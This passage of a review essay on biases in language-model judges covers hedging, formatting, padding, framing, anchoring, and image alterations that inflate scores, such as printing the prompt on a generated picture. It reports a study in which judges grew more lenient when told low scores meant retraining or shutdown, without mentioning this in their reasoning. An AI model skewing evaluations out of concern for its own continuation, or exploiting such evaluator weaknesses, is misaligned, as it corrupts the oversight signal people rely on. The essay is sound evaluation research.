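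The smaller part of EMBER supports the same conclusion. It has 823 pairs with one correct and one wrong output for the same instruction, in all nine combinations of plain, certain and doubtful wording. The researchers ran each pair in both orders. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was confident, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 77.0% to 52.2%, close to chance, and Llama-3-70B's from 88.5% to 75.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%. Yet all five judges did even worse when the hedged correct answer was paired with a plainly worded wrong one (46.8%, 72.0% and 88.3% for the same three), so the confident wording, if anything, slightly hurt the wrong answer.

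Human graders' accuracy hardly changed with either kind of phrase. Nine people graded 100 of the question-answering items against the reference answers, three people for each wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. With different people grading each version and only 100 items, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points, but would be very unlikely to miss one of 47 points. Agreement between graders, corrected for chance, was somewhat lower on hedged answers than on plain ones (a kappa of 0.676 against 0.786), so hedging may have made the task a little harder for people too.

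The result with the most practical importance is that phrases of doubt sharply lowered GPT-4o's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons without markers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added phrases of doubt to its outputs. The same judge lost just three points on GPT-4's hedged answers when it had a reference. In the model comparison, both outputs could be right or both wrong, which probably left the judge with less to go on besides the wording. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it not to express uncertainty.

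Judges of image answers often have only a picture, which they may misread, and no reference answer, so I expect hedging to matter at least as much for them.

 That is an extrapolation, though. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* itself lists judges of multimodal answers as a matter for later work.

### Markdown and plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five text-only judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions for 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and instruction following. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. A tie was the expected verdict because the content was the same.

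The measure is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. If markdown wins 80 of 100 comparisons and prose wins 10, with 10 ties, the score is +0.70. A judge unaffected by formatting would score near zero, whether it declares ties or splits its choices evenly. In tests run between April and June 2025, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, measured with identical answers in both positions, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

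To test whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each went through 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Llama's percentage understates its preference for markdown, because it declared many ties and chose prose only 3% of the time. Llama's net score on these pairs is +0.70, compared with about +0.14 for the two people and +0.13 for GPT-4o.

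The human sample is very small, and one of the two annotators designed the study. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who chose the first answer all 30 times. The other two agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests they had no shared preference to measure. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points either way. Even at 70%, the human figure would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%, but two other annotators could have different tastes.

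The preference also depends heavily on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini leaned towards markdown (+0.25), Claude had no net preference (0), and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only ten questions. Still, the pattern makes sense if the judges are partly responding to readability, since numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow but interrupt a story.

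Both answers in a pair have the same content, so the experiment shows which features judges prefer when content is equal. It doesn't test whether judges would choose a wrong answer with markdown over a correct one without it. The preference for markdown could still matter when judges supply the training signal, as they did for LLaVA-OneVision, whose answers became more structured.

### Padding

The same study has 50 pairs in which one answer is meant to expand on the other without adding facts, averaging 178 words against 64. In 16 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length. On the equivalent measure, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude −0.12.

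Another 25 pairs compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually chose the full one, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. This proves little about Llama and the Gemini models, because a bias toward longer answers would produce the same choices. It is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which favoured the complete answers but not the padded ones.

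In their text-only study of July 2026, Yang and colleagues padded answers with a fixed generic string. This is safer than using padding written by a model, which can include a useful explanation, but the result depends on one particular string. They tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Verbosity bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 for the four MiniMax judges, the strongest of the eight in the main comparison. The paper does not define the measure exactly, but it is presumably the share of verdicts that the padding changed.

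On that reading, padding affected the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, more than swapping the two answers did, which changed 32.0% of its verdicts. For the MiniMax judges, the two effects were about the same size, with swaps changing between 11.7% and 14.7% of verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer less than half the time even without padding, so its verdicts were little better than guesses and it is not surprising that they changed easily. The results for the stronger judges are more useful, and roughly one in eight of their verdicts still depended on padding.

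The closest evidence for judges that see images is a side experiment by Lee and colleagues. They took 200 samples from MM-JudgeBias and wrote a longer version of each answer by hand, adding redundant sentences without changing its meaning. Five multimodal judges then chose between the original and the padded version, in both orders, and were scored on how often they preferred the original. Some judges strongly favoured the padded answers, and the five together did worse on this test than on a similar one for position bias.

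That comparison with position bias is shaky because the two scores mean different things. The position score measures whether a judge keeps the same preference after the answers are swapped, so the ideal is 1. In the padding test, a judge that found the two versions equally good and picked at random would score 0.5, and 1 is ideal only if filler makes an answer worse. The scores that indicate a problem are those well below 0.5. The format may also exaggerate the effect, since Khan and colleagues found that judges react to harmless changes more often when they have to pick a winner. Still, the experiment shows that some judges prefer a longer answer that adds no information, even when they have access to the image.

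### Invented citations and emotional tone

CALM, the catalogue of twelve judge biases from Ye and colleagues, includes three tests in which a language model rewords an answer by padding it, adding an invented citation or giving it an emotional tone. All the tests are text-only, and the judges date from 2024. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, beyond the share that changed when the judgment was repeated with no rewording.

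| Judge | Padding | Emotional tone | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8% | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5% | 33.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 29.9% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4 | 8.3% | 29.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7% | 33.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.0% | 34.3% | 12.5% |

The citation figures are inexact because the citations were added to 150 questions, while the baseline covers all 439 in the set. The differences between judges are still too large for this mismatch to explain. An invented citation had almost no effect on GPT-4 Turbo but changed about a quarter of ChatGPT's verdicts. Invented web addresses had less influence than invented books or quotations. In some cases, the judge explicitly listed the citation in its written reasons as a point in the answer's favour.

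An invented citation adds a false statement to the answer, so it is not quite a neutral change. A judge has good reason to lower the score if it spots the invention, and no reason to raise it if it cannot check the citation. Answers about images can also cite evidence that isn't there, as in the example from Zou and colleagues, where the answer claims that a park's name is inscribed on a bench. In that case, though, the judge had the photograph and could have checked.

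Tone had the largest effect for five of the six judges, and an emotional tone counted against an answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone usually made judges less accurate, while rewriting the worse answer that way made them more accurate. A cheerful tone did the least harm and a fearful tone did the most.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of CALM's tests on newer text-only judges in October 2026 and corrected some weaknesses in the design. CALM always showed the better answer first, which makes a judge biased towards the first answer look accurate, so they shuffled the order. They also added padding and citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge that dislikes padding passes when only the worse answer is padded, so its dislike shows only when the better answer is padded.

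The experiments mainly tested typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. All eight were biased in at least three of twelve tests, and tone affected them most. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The conventional judges from 2026 were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds.

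The fall to 42% is less serious than it sounds, because both answers in this part of the data reach the correct result and the "better" one is only clearer and more coherent. It may be reasonable for a judge to prefer a slightly muddled solution to one written in a frightened or angry tone.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that in most tests the changes mainly reversed verdicts the typed decision models had been unsure about. This fits EMBER, where hedging hurt Llama-3-70B far more when it had no reference answer. The finding also gives some reason to worry about images, because a judge that cannot tell how many bicycles are in a picture has little besides the wording to go on.

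### Whether polish is real quality

Judges that reward clear, well-organised answers are not necessarily biased, because such answers are arguably better. How far this holds depends on what the judge was asked to do.

The judges' preference for formatted answers is fairly easy to defend. Soumik's basic prompt did not tell them to ignore presentation, and they preferred markdown most strongly where headings and lists are most useful. The human check is evidence against this defence, but with two people and 30 pairs it was too small to settle whether readers of technical answers would agree with the judges. The judges' preferences about tone are also fairly easy to defend, since most people would rather not read a mathematics solution written in an angry tone.

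A judge's preference for padded answers is harder to defend. CALM tells the judge to ignore length, so switching to the longer answer violates that instruction unless the extra words add something. But CALM also tells the judge to consider helpfulness, and a model that expands an answer may accidentally make it easier to follow. That is less likely when a person has written the filler to be redundant, as in the multimodal test by Lee and colleagues.

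The defence fails for EMBER's question-answering test, because the judge had a reference answer and had to assess only whether the answer was correct, not its style or helpfulness. Human graders doing the same task were about as accurate with hedged answers as with plain ones. The best argument for rejecting hedged answers is that some hedges partly take back the claim. One published example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict examiner might refuse it credit. But if rejecting hedged answers were the correct standard, it would be odd for Llama-3-8B to reject about half of the correct hedged answers and Llama-3-70B fewer than one in ten.

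EMBER can settle the point because it includes both correct and wrong answers and has the judge assess only correctness. Formatting and padding need to be tested the same way before anyone can say they inflate accuracy scores. With the bicycle photograph, a tester would add markdown or padding to the answer "five", leave "four" plain, and ask the judge only which count is right.

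## Experiments that reword the question or the grading instructions

Suppose a photograph shows four bicycles and a user asks, "What are the five bicycles leaning against?" The answering model may repeat the false count and write, "The five bicycles are leaning against a wall." That answer should lose marks for the error. But the judge is given the same question, and if it also treats the false count as correct, it will probably give the answer a high score. The two-by-two design separates the answering model's error from the judge's.

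### Loaded questions and the models that answer them

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measures how loaded questions affect the answering model. Experts in law, medicine and finance set the correct answer for each case, and nine open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered many versions of the question. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name. The correct legal category is "courts". Given the same facts, the models had to say in one version whether this is a courts question and in another whether it is a consumer question.

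On multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy was 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the wording favoured the correct option and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. The last range probably understates the effect, because it includes versions that offer a weak reason for an answer, and in the published yes-or-no example, such a version still names the correct category. When the question simply named a wrong option, accuracy ranged from 27.5% for Mistral 7B to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. In every case, each model answered at least one of the yes-or-no versions incorrectly.

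FramingQA measures how framing affects answering, not grading. Its results are still a reason for concern about judges, because a judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself from a prompt that contains the loaded question. But a judge also sees a finished answer and has a different task, so these figures don't show how large a grading effect would be.

### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

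In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the judge's system prompt. They collected 1,520 text responses of four kinds: correct and safe, subtly harmful or misleading, overtly harmful, and refusals. Three text-only judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled each response safe or unsafe. The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three prompts added a short notice about the consequences of the evaluation: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

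The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of "unsafe" verdicts, averaged over the three judges in the paper's detailed results. A negative number means the judges became more lenient. HarmBench and WildGuard are two sets of safety prompts.

| Response | HarmBench, retraining | HarmBench, shutdown | HarmBench, deployment | WildGuard, retraining | WildGuard, shutdown | WildGuard, deployment |
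|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.7 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Subtly harmful | −6.4 | −4.3 | −7.0 | −1.4 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Overtly harmful | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Refusal | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

On HarmBench, the notices had their largest effect on subtly harmful responses, where the right verdict is least obvious. With the deployment notice, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of them unsafe instead of 33.1%. It also labelled fewer correct responses unsafe (8.1% instead of 9.4%), which is an improvement. But the gap between the two groups shrank from 23.7 points to 15.2, so the judge was more lenient and also worse at telling them apart.

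The effect is much weaker on WildGuard than on HarmBench. Across all combinations of judge, response type and notice, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of 36 cases on HarmBench and rose in 3. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. On MT-Bench, which contains general questions, DeepSeek-V3 became up to 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers but up to 11.3 points stricter towards refusals. Gupta and colleagues describe the leniency as systematic, which fits the HarmBench results better than those on the other two datasets.

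It is also unclear which part of the notice caused the change. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, because a harmful model would reach millions of people, but on HarmBench it mostly made them more lenient. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. Another possibility is that judges react to any paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The experiment can't rule this out because it had no control notice that left out the consequences. Each judge also graded each response only once under each prompt, so all three notices are compared with the same baseline run. If that run happened to be strict, judges would look more lenient under all three notices. This is less likely for the two judges that ran at temperature zero.

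Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the notices and found none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this kind of framing. But the search used a list of keywords that included "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, some about making dangerous chemicals. The detailed results also list only about ten DeepSeek-R1 verdicts per group on MT-Bench, where there should be 80, so some of the reasoning may have been missing. Testing the search on a few passages known to mention the notice would have made the finding more convincing.

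### Showing the judge an earlier score

Some systems send an answer back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the prompt for grading the new version may still include the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score influences the next one. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand.

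GPT-5.2 wrote one answer of moderate to good quality for each of 20 text tasks, and eight text-only judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The judges worked under three conditions:

- With no metadata, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- With revision framing, the prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- With an earlier score, the prompt described the answer as a revision and added an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

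Each judge graded every answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 attempts in all. The table compares the earlier-score condition with the no-metadata condition.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
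| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The intervals are wide despite the many gradings because Kapetanovic and colleagues resampled the 20 tasks instead of treating each repeated grading as new evidence. Newer models have since replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but their large shifts show that a model can be strong for its time and still anchor heavily.

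Scores fell in these results. The earlier scores were all below the pass mark, because the workflow that the study imitates does not send accepted answers back. A high earlier score might well raise a new one, but the experiment did not test this.

For one creative-writing text, describing the answer as a revision was enough to lower GPT-4.1's average score from 5.00 to 4.80. With an earlier score, the average was 4.36. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the drop may have come mainly from the information that the answer had failed before. On one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The attempt number appeared only alongside the earlier score, which makes their effects hard to separate.

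The 20-task experiment has no correctness labels, but a second experiment used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns against a policy. A small classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors with no metadata and 23.0% with revision framing, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. On the 219 items that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers put a false earlier label in the prompt.

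A system that grades an answer again usually needs a fresh opinion. If the new score partly copies the old one, two low scores look like agreement between two gradings when there was really only one. Still, the judge might reasonably give the earlier score some weight, as a second examiner might after seeing the first examiner's mark, because nobody told it that the earlier scores were random.

### Naming an author

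The judge's prompt may also name the author of an answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, revealing which models had written the answers made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found much larger effects with some human authors. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one without an author and nine with an author such as "a person", "a person from China" or a particular AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

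When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed it by less than one point. Attributing them to a person from China lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On that subject, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

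The explanations suggest that the models sometimes assessed whether a statement suited its author instead of whether they agreed with it. Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when its author was "a person" and 0% when its author was "a person from China", because a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2 gave a proposal for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because it did not match the American system.

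Germani and Spitale measured agreement with opinions, which have no correct answer, so their experiment cannot show that a label makes a judge accept errors. Nationality is also less relevant to a bicycle count than to a statement about Taiwan, and a label such as "expert" seems more likely to affect how a judge scores a count. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) had language-model judges choose between two responses, one labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed the first response's selection rate by 18 percentage points, while swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points.

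The judges' explanations almost never mentioned these labels, or the date labels in a related test, where judges favoured responses marked as recent. This supports Gupta and colleagues' finding that written reasons can leave out the framing. An expert label is arguably weak evidence of quality, so there is a case for giving it some weight, but users cannot object to this if the judge does not mention it.

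### Asking the same thing in the negative

The wording of the grading question can change a verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave 14 text-only judges pairs of opposite questions about the same text, such as whether an answer is truthful and whether it is not truthful. The other pairs covered toxicity, grammar and whether a response gives usable help with a forbidden goal. Answering "yes" to both questions in a pair, or "no" to both, is a contradiction.

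Every judge gave contradictory verdicts on some pairs. The table gives the range within each model family. The lean is the share of "yes" verdicts across both wordings minus 50%, so a consistent judge has a lean of zero.

| Family | Judges | Contradictory pairs | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 7.9% to 66.3% | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 7.0% to 59.5% | −18.2 to +2.2 |
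| OpenAI | 4 | 5.7% to 7.6% | −1.4 to −0.6 |

The rate for the most consistent judge, GPT-5-mini, was 5.7%. When Hwang and colleagues ran that judge three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed in only 0.8% of cases, so random variation between runs explains little of the 5.7%. They did not report the same check for the other judges.

All four Llama judges leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI judges towards "no", while the Qwen judges went both ways. The lean is half the difference between the share of pairs with two "yes" verdicts and the share with two "no" verdicts, so the gap between the positive and negative questions is twice the lean. Llama 3.3 70B, with a lean of +2.4, found the property (truthful, toxic and so on) in 4.8 percentage points more of the texts when asked the positive question than when asked the negative one. GPT-5, with a lean of −1.4, found it in 2.8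 points fewer.

A judge that leans towards "yes" will therefore pass more answers if the question is "Is this answer correct?" and fewer if it is "Is this answer incorrect?" The lean also varies by subject. After removing each judge's own tendency, Hwang and colleagues found a lean towards "yes" of about 3 points on grammar and toxicity, and a similar lean towards "no" on truthfulness and forbidden help. So a Llama judge that leans towards "yes" on average may not be generous about factual answers.

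The family pattern also has clear exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, while the smaller 7B model did so on 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 3B, the model with the lean of −18.2, often answered "no" regardless of the question.

Some contradictions may arise because negative questions are awkward to answer. A "no" to "Is the answer not truthful?" could mean that the answer is truthful or that it is not. But this doesn't explain every contradiction, because the judges' published reasons can also conflict. GPT-5 assessed a response that described a violent video game. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said "yes" and listed specific design elements. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also said "yes" and called it high-level and generic.

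### Captions and false premises in questions about images

The closest multimodal evidence is a test in MM-JudgeBias that adds a detailed caption to the question. The mean BC was 0.856, near the bottom of the range for the benchmark's four neutral changes. Variation between repeated runs could by itself lower BC to about that level, so the captions may have had very little effect on many of the judges.

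Even a BC well below the noise level would not show that captions inflate scores. Suppose two judges each give 8 to a hundred answers about the bicycle photograph, half of them correct ("four") and half wrong ("five"). The tester adds a caption that mentions four bicycles. One judge raises the correct answers to 9 and lowers the wrong ones to 7, while the other does the reverse. Both have a BC of 0.857 and an average signed shift of zero, although the caption made the first judge's scores more accurate and the second's less accurate.

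The example also shows that BC can penalise a judge for improving, because a caption with the right count works like a reference answer. A caption about the weather or the wall would test framing more cleanly.

No published experiment seems to have graded the same answer about an image with both a neutral question and one that presupposes something false. Such an experiment would directly test the problem described at the start of this section. Without it, the evidence comes from FramingQA, which tests models that answer questions, and from studies of text-only judges.

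Such a test would need questions whose correct answer stays the same when the wording changes. If an image shows four bicycles and a user asks what the five bicycles are leaning against, a good answer should point out the mistake, so the false premise changes what the judge ought to reward. A better pair would be "How many bicycles are there?" and "A passer-by counted five bicycles. How many are there?" In both versions "four" is fully correct and "five" is wrong, so a higher score for "five" in the second version would be inflation.

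### Context that should change the verdict

An organisation writes its own grading instructions so that the judge applies its standard, and a judge that ignored every change of wording would be useless to it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 text-only judges change their verdicts when they should.

One study gave the judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, while another counted even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Accuracy under the usual definition was also nearly the same whether or not the prompt included that definition, which suggests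 that the judges were applying a standard they had learned in training.

When Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the prompts into categories 1 and 2 by the same rules, the judges made more than twice as many of the changes that the new definitions required. The judges could evidently follow the rules, at least in part, but the labels "safe" and "unsafe" made them revert to their usual standard.

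They did use some relevant context. On 194 English prompts that depended on recent slang or events, adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score (which penalizes both missed unsafe prompts and false alarms) by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations taken from other prompts caused no notable drop, although they changed some individual verdicts.

That last result seems to conflict with the studies of consequences, earlier scores and authors, in which irrelevant context did change verdicts. The difference may be that an earlier score of 2 or the label "expert" hints at the right verdict, while an explanation of somebody else's slang does not. If so, a caption about the weather should have little effect on a judge of images, and a question that mentions five bicycles could have more. The studies used different judges and tasks, though, so this is a guess.

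The objection does change how a test of grading instructions should work. A judge that keeps its scores when "poor" becomes "weak" may be robust, or it may be ignoring the instructions. The tester should therefore include a change that alters the standard, just as breaking changes accompany neutral ones. For example, one set of instructions could require only the correct number of bicycles, and a second set could also require their locations. An answer of just "four" should get full marks under the first set and lose some under the second.

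## Experiments that alter the image

Altering an image can affect a judge differently depending on whether it is scoring the image itself or an answer about the image, so results from one setting do not automatically carry over to the other. Suppose someone prints the word "bicycles" across a picture of four bicycles. If the judge is scoring the picture as the output of an image generator, the stray word is a flaw. If the picture is a photograph and a model was asked how many bicycles it shows, the picture is evidence for checking the answer, and "four" is correct with or without the word. A judge could reward printed text in a generated picture and still ignore it when checking an answer.

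### Generated pictures

The clearest evidence of inflation comes from generated pictures. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced FRAME, a benchmark of 500 pictures, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, including one for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The researchers often changed details before passing the instruction to the image generator DALL-E 3, for example to four flamingos in a rainforest, so that the picture would match the original instruction poorly. People then scored from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched the original instruction. The average was 2.57, so many of the pictures deserve a low score.

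Eight judges scored each picture from 0 to 5 for quality, coherence and relevance, and gave only a number. They then scored altered versions. The alterations were a change of brightness, gamma correction (which mainly affects the midtones), a black border, boxes around the main objects, and three kinds of printed text: the label "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction. Pictures of people also went through a beauty filter.

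Printing the whole instruction on the picture had the most consistent effect. These are some of the average scores.

| Judge | Pictures | Original | With instruction | Rise in points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Indoor | 1.78 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Indoor | 1.14 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 44% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Animals | 3.17 | 4.56 | 1.39 | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Indoor | 1.11 | 2.30 | 1.19 | 108% |
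| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Outdoor | 2.86 | 3.99 | 1.13 | 40% |

Hwang and colleagues mostly discuss percentage increases, which depend heavily on the starting score. LLaVA-1.5's scores rose by almost the same number of points on indoor and outdoor scenes, but the indoor percentage is more than twice as large because the indoor starting score was so low. GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision had the same percentage increase, though LLaVA-OneVision's scores rose by nearly three times as many points. High starting scores limit the possible percentage increase. LLaVA-OneVision gave the original indoor scenes 4.51 on average, so no alteration could have raised that average by more than about 11%.

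Any rise in score from printing the instruction on the picture is hard to defend. The judge already has the instruction in its prompt, and nobody asked for a sentence across the picture, so a sound judge would keep the score the same or lower it. Whether brightening should raise the score is less clear, because the judge is rating quality and a dark picture may look better when it is lighter.

### How much of the success rate is luck

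FRAME's summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the altered pictures scored higher on average than the originals. Each judge has 34 cases, one for each combination of alteration and type of picture. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 64.71%, and GPT-4o's was 67.65%. Any rise counts as a success, including GPT-4o's 0.1% rise for outdoor scenes after gamma correction, which left its rounded average at 2.37.

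If the alterations had no effect, random variation would still raise the average score in about half of the 34 cases, or 17. The average rose in 22 cases for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for the other model. Chance alone would produce at least 22 increases about 6% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini's result is only weak evidence that the alterations raise its scores.

Even 50% is too low a baseline for most of the alterations, because the researchers tried several versions of each and reported the most effective one for each judge and type of picture. They tried 16 settings each for brightness and gamma, seven border widths and five text positions. If the text has no effect, the averages for the original and the five text positions are all equally likely to be the highest, so at least one position will beat the original five times out of six.

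The table shows the results of applying this reasoning to the published averages of all eight judges. Some alterations have fewer cases because outdoor scenes got no boxes or keywords, and only pictures of people got the beauty filter.

| Alteration | Versions tried | Cases with a rise | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 5 | 40 of 40 | 33 |
| Keyword | 5 | 30 of 32 | 27 |
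| "Reference Image" | 5 | 21 of 40 | 33 |
| Brightness | 16 | 35 of 40 | 38 |
| Gamma correction | 16 | 34 of 40 | 38 |
| Black border | 7 | 33 of 40 | 35 |
| Boxes | 1 | 21 of 32 | 16 |
| Beauty filter | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |

On this calculation, chance alone would give each judge about 28 successes in 34 cases, or 82%. That is probably somewhat too high, because neighbouring settings, such as brightness 1.10 and 1.11, produce nearly the same picture, so their averages move together. But the rates for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are well below 82%, so they are not evidence that these judges are generally vulnerable to altered pictures.

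Of the image alterations, only the whole instruction had a clear effect. It raised the average score in every case, and in several cases by more than a full point. If the cases were independent, a rise in all of them would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The keyword may have a similar but weaker effect.

The evidence does not support a general effect of brightness, gamma or borders. The most effective brightness for GPT-4.1-mini was 0.9 for pictures of people, slightly darker than the original, and 1.7 for indoor scenes, much brighter than the original. A real preference for bright pictures would not produce that pattern, but selecting the best of 16 settings could easily produce it by chance. The "Reference Image" label may have lowered the scores of some pictures, since GPT-4o's average fell for all five picture types even with the label in its most effective position.

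A researcher drew the boxes by hand without searching for the best version, so they need separate treatment. They strongly affected two judges. GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 2.05 on indoor scenes and from 0.67 to 1.19 on animals, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 2.32 to 3.07 on people. If the changes in individual pictures' scores had a standard deviation of about one point, the average change over 100 pictures would have a standard error of 0.1, and these rises would be far too large to be noise. But LLaVA-OneVision's average fell on all four types of picture that had boxes, so this is a weakness of particular judges.

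I'm less sure that the boxes made GPT-4o's scores less accurate. A box around each flamingo might help a judge count them, and GPT-4o graded harshly and may have been missing objects. If its scores rose mostly for pictures that people had scored highly, the boxes improved its judgment. FRAME's human scores could be used to check this, but the published analysis compares only the judges' averages.

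### Choosing between two pictures

The printed instruction also affected pairwise comparisons. Hwang and colleagues used DALL-E 3 to make a second set of pictures with the same settings, and GPT-4.1-mini chose between each original and its counterpart, shown in both orders. In four of the five types, the originals won no more often than the second set. After the researchers printed the instructions on the originals only, the originals won more often in all four.

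This is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The same generator made both sets of pictures, so they should be about equally good, and a small advantage is enough to change which set leads. The prompt also asked the judge to avoid ties, which forces a choice even when the pictures are equally good. The text was in the position that had worked best on those same pictures.

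Besides printing text on a picture, people can substantially raise a judge's scores with image changes optimised to fool it, according to Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. Plain borders and boxes hardly changed the scores of the two small judges they tested.

### Edited pictures, with a check for noise

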